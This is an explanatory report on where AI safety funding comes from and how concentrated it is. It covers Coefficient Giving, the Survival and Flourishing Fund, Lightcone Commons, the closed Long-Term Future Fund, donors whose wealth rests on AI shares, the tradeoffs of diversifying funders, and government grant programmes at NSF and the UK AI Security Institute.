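# Funding AI safety work from outside Open Philanthropy and effective altruism

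## Who pays for AI safety work

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. The term also covers related policy work and training programmes. AI companies and governments employ some of the people who do this work. Many others work in nonprofits, in university groups or on their own, and rely on grants. For about a decade, the largest source of those grants has been Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, gives mainly through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Several of the next-largest sources also have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most cost-effective ways of doing good.

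Researchers and founders in the field often hear that they should look for money elsewhere, from governments, universities, mainstream foundations, companies or investors. The advice became more pressing in late 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX removed another large EA-linked funder, and again in 2024, when Good Ventures withdrew from some areas. Some organisations already follow this advice. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs a grantmaking team at Coefficient, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that one reason a group Coefficient rates highly may still have a budget gap is that it wants other funders, whose money is scarcer than Coefficient's.

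### The main funders and their ties

Coefficient began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Good Ventures has no staff of its own. Applicants deal only with Coefficient, whose staff look for projects, investigate them and recommend grants. Good Ventures pays for most of these grants.

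Open Philanthropy's new name, Coefficient Giving, came with a plan to bring in other donors. The organisation turned its programme areas into funds that outsiders can join, and offered to build separate lists of grants for donors who want to decide for themselves (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Another reason for the change was confusion over the old name. In *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, Aaron Gertler (2025) recalled journalists who thought the organisation belonged to OpenAI and applicants who took it for the Open Society Foundations. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million in 2025, out of a total above $1 billion for all causes. It is unclear how much of the outside money went to AI. The two largest funds that Coefficient opened with partners in 2024 and 2025 dealt with lead poisoning and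 economic growth.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organised grants since 2019 for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. In its method, called the S-Process, SFF recruits part-time evaluators, who each state how much good another dollar would do for each applicant at every level of funding. The funder then decides how much to trust each evaluator, and software turns these preferences into a list of grants. Funders who want to support the same project share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. In *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka (2026) gives an example in which one funder would pay up to $100,000 for a project and another up to $150,000. The two share the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the last $50,000.

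Habryka's post announced a platform, also called Lightcone Commons, that opens this method to anyone who gives away $100,000 or more a year. The platform charges a 5% fee on top of each grant, of which 2% goes to the evaluators.

Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors, so most of the money it moves belongs to its clients. But Coefficient Giving helped pay Longview's early running costs. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview is closing its public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund.

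Individuals and very new projects usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which the Centre for Effective Altruism started in 2017. It gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders that the grant platform Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026. The fund closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), its outgoing head wrote that other grantmakers now funded much of the same work and that the managers had better uses for their time. Grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and to work close to policy had also caused friction, because they created legal and reputational risk for the Centre. About $2.8 million of the remaining balance was to go to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million to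 a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

### How concentrated the money is

Manifund's list has thirteen funders. The eight that expect to give most in 2026 are these:

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($M) | Expected in 2026 ($M) | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Clients and fund donors |
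| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Swiss nonprofit that seeks no donations |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | More than a dozen donors |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | Tallinn; in 2026 also Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and smaller funders |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Several donors |
| Five others together | 17 | 53 | Various |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

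Funder concentration, the share of a field's money that comes from its largest source, falls from about 72% in 2025 ($409 million of $566 million) to about 54% in 2026 ($1,000 million of $1,852 million). Giving by Coefficient, the largest source, grows roughly two and a half times between the two years, while everyone else's grows more than fivefold, from $157 million to $852 million.

The 2025 share is probably a little high. Manifund reached $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's funds, and the smaller one, at $85 million, also pays for EA community work and other catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, which would lower the share to 69%. The 2025 data also has no entry for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in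 its first eighteen months. If Astralis gave all of that in 2025 and Coefficient's figure stayed at $409 million, the share would again be 69%.

The $1 billion figure for 2026 looks like a fair estimate for AI, and possibly a low one. Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks in general, in which case it would overstate AI funding. But Coefficient wrote in September that it expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone, and it counted biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year. Muehlhauser had also written in May of roughly $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, with further money from other donors.

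Most of the uncertainty is in the figures for funders other than Coefficient. The $200 million for Longview comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit and includes animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. If those three and Astralis gave only half the amounts projected in the table, Coefficient's share would be 65%, so much of the fall from 72% to 54% depends on these funders giving as planned.

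Three overlaps in the list could cause double counting, but together they come to less than 1% of the 2026 total. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 and appears in the list with $11 million of its own. The last of the LTFF's money is probably counted twice, once under its successor and once under Lightcone Commons. Some grants of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pass through Manifund.

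Unpublished grants are a bigger problem for anyone who relies on public databases. Coefficient's database listed about $287 million for the two funds in 2026, although Coefficient says it committed $352 million in August alone. The missing grants included its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Commitments also differ from yearly spending. The research lab Redwood Research will receive its latest grant, of more than $70 million, over two years, and the forecasting and data group Epoch AI will receive its $68 million over three.

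The list also leaves out nearly all government programmes and everything AI companies spend on their own safety teams, so the percentages describe philanthropy and are a poor guide to the field's whole budget. Philanthropy is often the relevant source of funding for an independent nonprofit, though a university laboratory may have more sources.

Much of this funding is hard to get without connections. Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and the OpenAI Foundation find most of their grantees themselves or offer no way to apply. Six funders on the list take general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund, the Transformative AI Fund and the GTR AI Safety Fund, a new Berlin programme funded by the investor Jan Beckers. These six expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or a sixth of the funding from outside Coefficient.

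### What counts as EA-linked

The advice is often phrased as leaving "EA money", but it is hard to say which funders that covers. A funder is usually called EA-linked if its money or decisions come mainly from people in or close to the movement. The LTFF clearly qualified, because it was a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Coefficient is harder to classify. Asked about the EA label in Ben Smith's (2026) *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, chief executive Alexander Berger said that it had "a lot of baggage" and that many staff come from outside EA, but also that Coefficient still pays for much of the movement's infrastructure. Gertler, writing for an EA audience, said that the name change did not affect Coefficient's relationship with the movement.

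SFF is even harder to classify. Its evaluators in 2025 included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, but also Irene Solaiman and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom few would call effective altruists. According to Habryka, Tallinn has funded longevity research and campaigns for the legal rights of rivers.

The EA-linked share of funding depends on which funders count as EA-linked. If only Coefficient, Longview, and the LTFF and its successor count, the share is 83% of the 2025 total and 65% of the 2026 total. If everyone counts except the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, a science funder, the shares are 98% and 85%. On either definition, EA-linked funders account for most of the money, but a grantee cannot tell from the label which of its grants would disappear together.

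### Funds and fortunes

To see who pays for AI safety work, it is better to count the individual donors. The main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $63.13 million in 2026, up from $34.33 million in 2025. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Tallinn as the only funder that year. In 2026 Tallinn supplied almost the same amount, $34.10 million. Moskovitz, one of the two people behind Good Ventures, supplied the other $29.03 million, which accounts for practically all of the growth in the field's best-known alternative to Good Ventures.

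Applicants had no obvious way to plan for this, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's call for applications named only Tallinn as the round's funder. An organisation that applied in the spring to reduce its dependence on Moskovitz could have learned in September that he was paying part of its grant.

A hypothetical organisation with a budget of $1 million might receive $600,000 from Coefficient, $300,000 from SFF and $100,000 from Lightcone Commons. It would have three funders, the largest supplying 60%. But if Good Ventures paid for the whole Coefficient grant, and Moskovitz supplied 46% of the SFF grant (his share of the round) and about 21% of the Lightcone grant (his share of the pledges at launch), his fortune would supply about $759,000, or 76% of the budget. His share of real grants will differ because each funder trusts different evaluators. Lightcone Commons also no longer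 publishes how much most of its funders contribute.

Funding from separate donors can also fall at the same time. Tallinn pledged $10 million to the first Lightcone round on the condition that others gave $10 million. The other pledges at launch came to at least $14.3 million, about $5 million of it from Moskovitz. Without that $5 million, the listed minimum would have been $9.3 million, too little to meet Tallinn's condition. For a while, then, applicants could have lost Tallinn's money too if Moskovitz had withdrawn, though that risk has probably passed now that the round is expected to reach $45 million. Tallinn and Moskovitz also both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, so some of their wealth depends on the same company.

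An SFF grant from Moskovitz still differs from a Coefficient grant because different people choose the recipients. Muehlhauser did not know many of the organisations in a recent SFF batch and had doubts about some that he did know, which suggests that a group Coefficient has turned down may still have a real chance at SFF, even if the money comes from the same fortune.

Funds with different donors can also share decision-makers. In 2023 the LTFF had many small donors, but its chair also worked at Open Philanthropy, which supported EA Funds, the organization that ran the LTFF. Staff on both sides thought the ties were close enough to announce a separation in a joint forum post. Today the evaluators for Lightcone Commons include Soares and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who previously evaluated applications for SFF, and Habryka and Caleb Parikh, who previously worked on the LTFF.

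This overlap will matter more if new donors arrive. Smith cites an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets for all causes. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects many of these donors to be busy and have no experience judging grants, so he recommends the platform to them. Coefficient was already advising dozens of other AI safety funders in May 2026, some of whom have billions to give.

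## What dependence on one funder costs, and what diversifying costs

### What can go wrong with one funder

The FTX Future Fund, the cryptocurrency exchange's charitable arm for catastrophic risks, opened in early 2022 and was gone by November, when the exchange went bankrupt. Nine days later, Evan Murphy (2022) estimated in *Proposal* that the fund had supplied $157 million, or 70%, of the $223 million that went that year to reducing catastrophic risks and improving the long-term future. The data combines AI safety with biosecurity and other fields, so the fund's share of AI safety funding alone could have been higher or lower.

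The loss also hurt groups that had never taken FTX's money, because the Future Fund's former grantees now applied to other funders. In 2023 the LTFF thought it was about $1 million a month short of what it needed for projects it wanted to support. Some people had also left their jobs to start AI safety groups when the Future Fund appeared, so more applicants were competing for roughly the same amount of money as before it existed.

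Whether a second funder would have helped is less clear. The commenter Larks, replying to Murphy, pointed out that a backup donor can step in after a collapse whether or not it gave before. This works if one charity loses its donor, but in November 2022 a whole field lost the same donor at once, and many charities were asking the backup donors for money. Larks also granted that an existing second donor has already vetted the charity and gives staff some reassurance.

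A solvent funder can also change its policy. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work. Benjamin Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, listed many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital sentience, outreach to high schools, and the rationality community, which includes the forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Todd had been a recommender in an SFF grant round, where many of these groups applied. He guessed that organisations in the affected categories could reach only about 25% of the field's philanthropic money, and estimated that their projects had to promise 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar to get a grant.

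These are one evaluator's estimates, but SFF's spending in that round fits them. It had planned to give $5–15 million, gave more than $19 million, and still left funding gaps. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, raised over $1.1 million in a month after it lost Open Philanthropy's support, but it had a large and loyal readership, which most groups on Todd's list did not.

Whether grantees hold back criticism of their main funder is harder to document. The best evidence comes from the ties between EA Funds and Open Philanthropy. Until 2023 Open Philanthropy covered all of EA Funds' operating costs. The chairs of the LTFF and of EA Funds' infrastructure fund both worked at Open Philanthropy, and their supervisor there sat on the board that oversaw EA Funds. When the two organisations agreed to separate, they hoped that people would become more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy and that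 EA Funds would feel less beholden to it. They planned for the chairs to step down and for the head of EA Funds to meet with a different board member. The plan shows that insiders worried about deference, but it is weak evidence of how often deference stopped anyone from criticising Open Philanthropy.

Separating the money was harder than separating the staff. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a match of $2 for every $1 from other donors, for six months and up to $3.5 million per fund. The LTFF expected about $120,000 a month from the public, or $360,000 with the match. Two-thirds of that income would still have come from Open Philanthropy, and the fund would have been $640,000 a month short.

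Political exposure became a more serious problem in September 2026, when three attacks on AI safety groups appeared within eight days. In a post on X, Kevin Bass (2026) urged Congress to investigate what he called the "Anthropic Network". His main target was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Bass alleged that Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion of stock in the AI company Anthropic, that this is most of its portfolio, and that METR therefore cannot judge Anthropic independently. Hudson Crozier (2026) made a similar charge in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

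Bass's figures are allegations, and the link to METR is looser than he suggests. Todd wrote in early 2025 that METR had received no recent funding from Open Philanthropy, so any dependence would have to come from later grants or from other funders with ties to Good Ventures. METR became a target anyway, and government money would not have protected it. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticised METR for working with RAND, a research organisation, and criticised RAND for getting more than half of its funding from the US government.

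Coefficient Giving accepts that its money can be a handicap in politics. According to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), right-of-centre groups benefit from funders who are recognisably right of centre, and groups working on European policy benefit from European funders. Todd thought there were probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States that did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation.

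### Why most organisations may be unable to diversify

There may not be enough money from other donors for every organisation to diversify. Marcus Abramovitch has made this argument about effective altruism as a whole. He counted about $778 million of EA funding in 2023, of which Open Philanthropy gave $691 million, or 89%. If organisations spend only money from this pool, the average share they get from Open Philanthropy, weighted by budget, must also be 89%. One organisation can then get less than 89% of its money from Open Philanthropy only if another gets more.

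Take three organisations with $10 million between them, of which one large donor gives $8.9 million:

| Organisation | Budget ($M) | Large donor ($M) | Others ($M) | Large donor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 80% |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| **Total** | **10.0** | **8.9** | **1.1** | **89%** |

C looks well diversified, but it takes nearly half of the other donors' money, and A gets none. Small organisations can diversify because they have little effect on the average. If all three refused to take more than half their budgets from the large donor, the $1.1 million from others would support only $2.2 million of work, and $7.8 million would go unspent.

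The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on which money counts as part of the pool. Abramovitch left out the $318 million that GiveWell moved because many of its donors are not effective altruists. Including it would have put Open Philanthropy's share at about 63%, ignoring any double counting. More importantly, the pool can grow. If B won an extra $2 million from a government agency, the large donor's share would fall from 89% to 74% without anyone having to cut back.

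Abramovitch doubted that much outside money was available, and asked who outside EA would pay for shrimp welfare. Some readers replied that many EA organisations never try to raise outside money, though they admitted that building the relationships can take years. Outside money should be easier to raise for AI safety than for shrimp welfare, since governments and companies have their own reasons to want AI safety.

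The constraint has also loosened within philanthropy. Funders other than Coefficient are projected to give AI safety about $852 million in 2026. If no grantee took more than half its budget from Coefficient, Coefficient could give up to that amount of its roughly $1 billion. With the 2023 numbers for all of EA, the same cap would have let Open Philanthropy give only $87 million of its $691 million. In practice Coefficient could give less than $852 million under the cap, because many of the other funders choose their own grantees and some of their money is Moskovitz's.

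Abramovitch recommended that organisations look for new funders over the long term, spend a little less, charge for some work, and otherwise accept that one donor will dominate. He thought few organisations should halve their budgets just to become less dependent.

### The price of a second funder

Joey Savoie, who runs a charity incubator called Ambitious Impact (AIM), reached nearly the opposite conclusion for his own organisation. In *Funding Diversification is a Tradeoff*, he points out that donors differ in how much they value a charity. Four donors might each think AIM worth supporting at a budget of $2 million, but only two at $4 million and one at $8 million. A charity that takes all the money on offer therefore gets most of its budget from its most enthusiastic donor.

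With a budget of $2 million, AIM can easily limit each donor to 25% of the total, and raising money for its operations takes about a tenth of one full-time post. Savoie expects that with a budget of $8 million, one or two funders would supply more than 80% and fundraising would take two full-time posts, and AIM chose to stay small. He thinks quadrupling the budget would let AIM do more good, but much less than four times as much, and that the extra $6 million could do more good elsewhere.

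The larger budget is both more concentrated and more work to raise, so these figures mostly measure the work of growing, not the work of diversifying at a given size. For budgets of the same size, Savoie's remark is a better guide: two funders mean two applications and two relationships, and so at least twice the time. He added in the comments that some funders might take ten times as long as others. If an organisation spends a tenth of a full-time post on its main funder and adds a second that takes ten times as long, the second will take up a whole post, which a team of sixty can absorb far more easily than a team of six.

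One commenter suggested holding a cash reserve instead. An organisation that spends $2 million a year and gets 80% of it from one donor would need $1.6 million to replace that donor for a year, or less if it cut its costs straight away. A reserve protects against sudden loss about as well as a second funder does, and doesn't require a yearly application. But it does nothing about political attacks or reluctance to criticise, and the organisation has to persuade someone, probably the same donor, to fund it. Savoie agreed that for charities with budgets under $1 million, knowing that other donors would step in if needed might be enough.

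Savoie's other argument for diversifying is that several funders act as a check on whether a project is any good. A commenter objected that this depends on the funder, since someone who gives because the team is charming has not tested whether its work is useful. Another commenter offered a more statistical version of Savoie's point. Every funder makes errors when estimating a charity's value, and the one willing to pay most has probably overestimated it, so a charity should stop growing when most competent funders would no longer pay for the growth. Savoie's rule is stricter. He wants charities to stay well above the bar because he expects a charismatic founder to raise about twice as much as an equally talented one without charisma, even from EA donors.

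Money from outside the movement is more of a net gain than money from an EA-linked funder. If an EA-linked funder turns down a charity, it will probably give the money to another project it thinks nearly as good, whereas an outside donor might otherwise have given to something with far less effect. But approval from a careful EA-linked funder is usually better evidence that a charity is effective. Savoie doubted that the gain from outside money is as large as people assume, because total charitable giving in the United States has stayed near 2% of GDP for years, which suggests that charities mostly win donors from each other.

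Outside donors also want things in return. A commenter who raises money for an animal charity described translating its results into measures that donors outside EA cared about but the charity did not. The commenter also said that such donors often push for less useful work. A $300,000 grant is worth closer to $200,000 if the grantee has to spend a third of it on work it would not otherwise do, and less after counting the time spent on reports.

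Having many funders can also harm the field. Ofer, another commenter on Murphy's proposal, imagined 100 funders who do not coordinate. If 99 of them think a project would make a catastrophe more likely and one disagrees, that one can fund it alone. With a single dominant funder, the project might never start. But a dominant funder can also be wrong and keep good projects from starting, as some people believe happened after 2024. Ofer's worry matters more for work such as publicity campaigns, where a bad project could do lasting damage, than for interpretability papers, where a bad one mostly wastes money.

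### When an outside dollar brings in another

Some organisations limit how much of their budget can come from one funder, which makes outside money more valuable to them. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its top grantees want a single source such as Good Ventures to provide only a minority of their money. If the limit is half, each new dollar from elsewhere lets the organisation accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient calls this an implicit match, and has sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches too.

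Suppose Good Ventures is willing to give an organisation $1 million, but the organisation can take no more than 50% of its budget from Good Ventures and has raised only $600,000 elsewhere. It can accept $600,000 and must turn down the other $400,000. If it then raises another $100,000 elsewhere, it can accept another $100,000 from Good Ventures, so its budget rises by $200,000. This matching ends when outside funding reaches $1 million, because the organisation can then accept the full amount Good Ventures is willing to give.

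The size of the match depends on the limit. If one funder may supply at most a share *c* of the budget, each outside dollar allows that funder to give up to *c*/(1 − *c*) dollars. That is 33 cents at a limit of 25% and $4 at a limit of 80%. A higher limit therefore gives the outside donor more leverage but the organisation less protection. If an organisation at its 50% limit loses a $200,000 outside grant, it must also give up $200,000 from Good Ventures or exceed its own limit.

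Many large funders do the opposite and fill whatever gap remains in a budget. Jasper Meyer, replying to Murphy, called this the "hidden zero problem", a term he credited to Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears. If a charity needs $10 million and a foundation always pays the remainder, an extra $1 million from small donors saves the foundation $1 million. The charity becomes less dependent on the foundation but does no more work. An organisation would do well to ask its first funder how it would respond to new donations before spending months looking for a second funder.

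Coefficient says it can usually recommend grants to outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. The reasons include matching funds from Good Ventures, areas that Good Ventures avoids, and mistakes that other funders can correct. But Coefficient has an interest in attracting donors, and it based the estimate on its own judgement of the grants. A match is also worth less to the field than to the grantee, since Good Ventures would probably have spent its half on something else.

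### Donors whose wealth rests on AI

Most of the new donors the field expects have made their money from AI companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. James Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company is also putting 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and matches some employees' donations. For comparison, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion.

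It is unclear how much of this money will reach AI safety, because global health and animal charities are seeking donations from the same people. The money is also not yet guaranteed, since Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable (Tatiana Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.

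The value of the shares can also change quickly. The price closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading and fell 13% on the second (Hamza Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*). The roughly 847 million shares Anthropic has promised its fund therefore lost about $10.7 billion in value in a day, about ten times what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety this year.

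An organisation that adds these donors to Moskovitz and Tallinn may not be much safer, because a fall in the value of AI companies could reduce what all of them can give. Austin Chen (2026), who runs Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, he asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted passed on a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher.

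Counting funders is a poor way to measure how much an organisation could lose if AI shares fell. For example, an organisation with a budget of $1 million could have four equal donors, two with half of their wealth in AI companies and two with all of it there. Suppose AI shares fall by 80%, everything else holds its value, and each donor cuts its giving in proportion to its losses. The first two donors cut their grants by 40% and the other two by 80%, so the organisation loses $600,000. If it had relied on a single donor with half of its wealth in AI, it would have lost $400,000. Real donors would probably cut less at first, because a foundation that spends a small part of its assets each year can draw on the rest.

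Someone else Chen consulted wondered whether a crash would matter much, since safety funding might be less useful if AI progress had slowed. That seems right if the crash happens because the technology disappoints. But Chen gave the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival. Donors whose money is in Anthropic would then lose it, while the danger from AI stayed the same or grew.

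AI wealth also leaves some other problems of dependence in place, and could make them worse. The new donors would make separate decisions, which helps a group that Good Ventures has dropped. But a group that evaluates Anthropic's models and depends on gifts from Anthropic's shareholders would be easier to attack than METR was in September, and might find it harder to publish bad news. Alina Maria Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Some campaigners also fear that Anthropic's staff will fund technical research but not groups that want to halt the development of more powerful AI.

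This money may not take a group any further from effective altruism either. Alex Shultz's hostile account, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026), points to the founders' long ties to the movement and to reports that some employees plan to give to EA-oriented organisations. A group that wants protection from a fall in AI shares needs funders whose budgets don't depend on those shares. If two such funders replaced the two fully exposed donors in the example above, the loss would be $200,000 instead of $600,000.

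## Government and university grants

Government budgets depend little on the price of AI shares, so governments are an obvious place to look for a second funder. In early 2022, when private money seemed plentiful, people in the field were already arguing about whether they wanted public money.

### The dispute over the National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of the basic research at American universities. In early 2022 it asked for topic suggestions for the 2023 round of its Convergence Accelerator, a programme of about $12.5 million. An EA Forum post, *Action*, recruited people to coordinate in suggesting AI safety. The idea came from the researcher Shiri Dori-Hacohen. By her account, a group of grantees had done the same for disinformation, NSF chose it as one of two topics for 2021, and $9 million in grants followed, including her own.

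Dori-Hacohen thought the grants' effects on the field would outlast any research they paid for, because new researchers would learn about AI safety and might move into it. Other supporters expected an NSF programme to make the subject respectable in universities and government.

Oliver Habryka, who later announced Lightcone Commons, thought NSF's involvement would probably do more harm than good. He had talked to several people in EA and AI alignment who had accepted government money, and believed they all regretted it because it had distorted their research. He also thought funders like NSF had derailed whole fields, such as nanotechnology, and worried that prestigious research on the dangers of advanced AI could speed up a race to build it. Another commenter expected the field to be diluted because reviewers with good credentials but little grasp of the problem would fund academics in neighbouring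 fields, who would relabel their existing work as safety.

Both critics also argued that the field already had more money than it could spend well. Habryka saw no substantial chance of that changing within a few years, but FTX collapsed in November. The prediction about dilution was more accurate.

NSF eventually funded AI safety through a separate programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* announced the call on the EA Forum after a year of negotiation. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the announced total, so this government funding came partly from Good Ventures.

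NSF later announced eleven awards worth $10.9 million, or about $1 million each. This is just over half of the $20 million, so the announcement may not cover everything the programme funded. Judging by NSF's short summaries, two projects deal directly with generative AI. One, at Harvard, develops checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT, and the other, at UCLA and Illinois, enforces safety constraints on what such systems produce. A Wisconsin project on detecting unfamiliar data applies to machine learning in general. The other eight concern self-driving cars, robots, power systems, or ways to train and verify machines that act on their own.

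The call invited work on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, but none of the summaries mentions it. In 2022, one supporter had suggested asking NSF to fund only interpretability. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* now lists the call as archived.

The commenter who predicted dilution was mostly right. Some of the work on monitoring may carry over to more capable systems, but a funder worried about models that deceive their overseers would have chosen very different projects. Habryka's larger fear has much less support, since $10.9 million was too little to redirect the field. It is harder to judge whether the funding brought the legitimacy its supporters hoped for. NSF returned in 2026 with a programme much closer to the field's own interests, but by then governments had many other reasons to care about AI.

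### The case for applying early

On LessWrong, advocates of government grants still want the money, but their main argument is now about influence. They expect governments to spend much more on AI safety soon without knowing what to fund. Nonprofits with good government contacts would then present themselves as AI safety experts and win grants for work such as educating people about the misuse of AI. Officials would learn from these first applications what an AI safety project looks like, and serious technical proposals would later seem strange to them. A group that applies now would therefore also help later applicants.

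SamuelK (2025), who works in procurement, writes in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* that AI contracts worth millions in Europe regularly go to the same consultants, most of whom know little about the issues. Safety groups can win this work too. The research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to study how to stop people using AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

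Early applicants can probably shape a programme that runs for years under the same officials. But in Dori-Hacohen's example, the influence came before anyone applied, while NSF was still choosing topics. Officials can use what they learn from a first round only if there is a second, which archived programmes do not have. Early applicants also do all the work of teaching officials, while later ones share the benefit. A small organisation should probably apply only if it would want the grant even without any influence on the programme.

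### What an application costs

Advocates admit that applying is slow, and usually cite two surveys of researchers. Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013) found in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* that Australian medical researchers spent an average of 34 working days on a proposal, counting everyone's time. New proposals took 38 days, including 27 of the lead researcher's time, and resubmissions took 28. The proposals ran to 80–120 pages, though the scientific case that reviewers needed took up only nine. Spending longer did not improve the chance of success, which was 21%.

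*To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 195 astronomers and psychologists in the United States. Lead researchers spent 116 hours on a proposal and their co-investigators spent a combined 55 hours, for a total of 171.

The advocates quote both surveys correctly, but the data is from 2012 or earlier and from other fields. Newer studies have similar results. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 25 days for lead applicants to two British research councils and 6 days for co-investigators, though only 9% of the applicants contacted answered that survey. *Can’t We Do Better?* (Schweiger, 2023) reports that energy researchers in Austria needed about 50 days.

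Most proposals fail, so the time behind each successful one is much longer. Dividing the time per proposal by the success rate gives the average:

| Applicants | Time per proposal | Success rate | Time per grant won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, medicine (Herbert and colleagues) | 34 days | 21% | 162 days |
| United States (von Hippel and von Hippel) | 171 hours | 20% | 855 hours, or 107 days |
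| United States, without recent grants | 171 hours | 12% | 1,425 hours, or 178 days |
| Austria, energy (Schweiger) | 50 days | about 17% | 300 days |

The third row is probably the best guide for an AI safety group that is new to government funding. Von Hippel and von Hippel reason that if a funder accepts 20% of proposals and teams with recent grants take half of the money, everyone else has a success rate of about 12%. The rate was even lower in their own sample of only 50 people, where one of the 15 applicants without a recent grant won funding, compared with 17 of the 35 who had one.

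If an hour of a researcher's time costs $100, a newcomer spends about $142,500 worth of time for each grant won, or 24% of the survey's average request of $596,000. At the 20% success rate, that share falls to 14%. Pollitt and colleagues put the cost of the British process at 13% of the money awarded, and applicants bear 89% of that cost. An application to an EA-linked funder may need only a couple of pages, so Savoie's guess that some funders take ten times as long as others seems reasonable here.

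### The Alignment Project, from application to payment

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, tried a lighter application process. Its Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked for at most 500 words on the problem and proposed solution, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget, plus a list of earlier work. Applications closed on 10 September, and the institute planned to reply a week later.

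Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to write a full proposal and a detailed budget. Each worked with a research sponsor from the institute, who advised on methods, scope and costs but was not on the panel that judged the proposals. The institute planned to announce its decisions in November, and recipients then had two weeks to sign the agreement. Projects were supposed to start within another two weeks, though applicants could ask for more time to hire staff.

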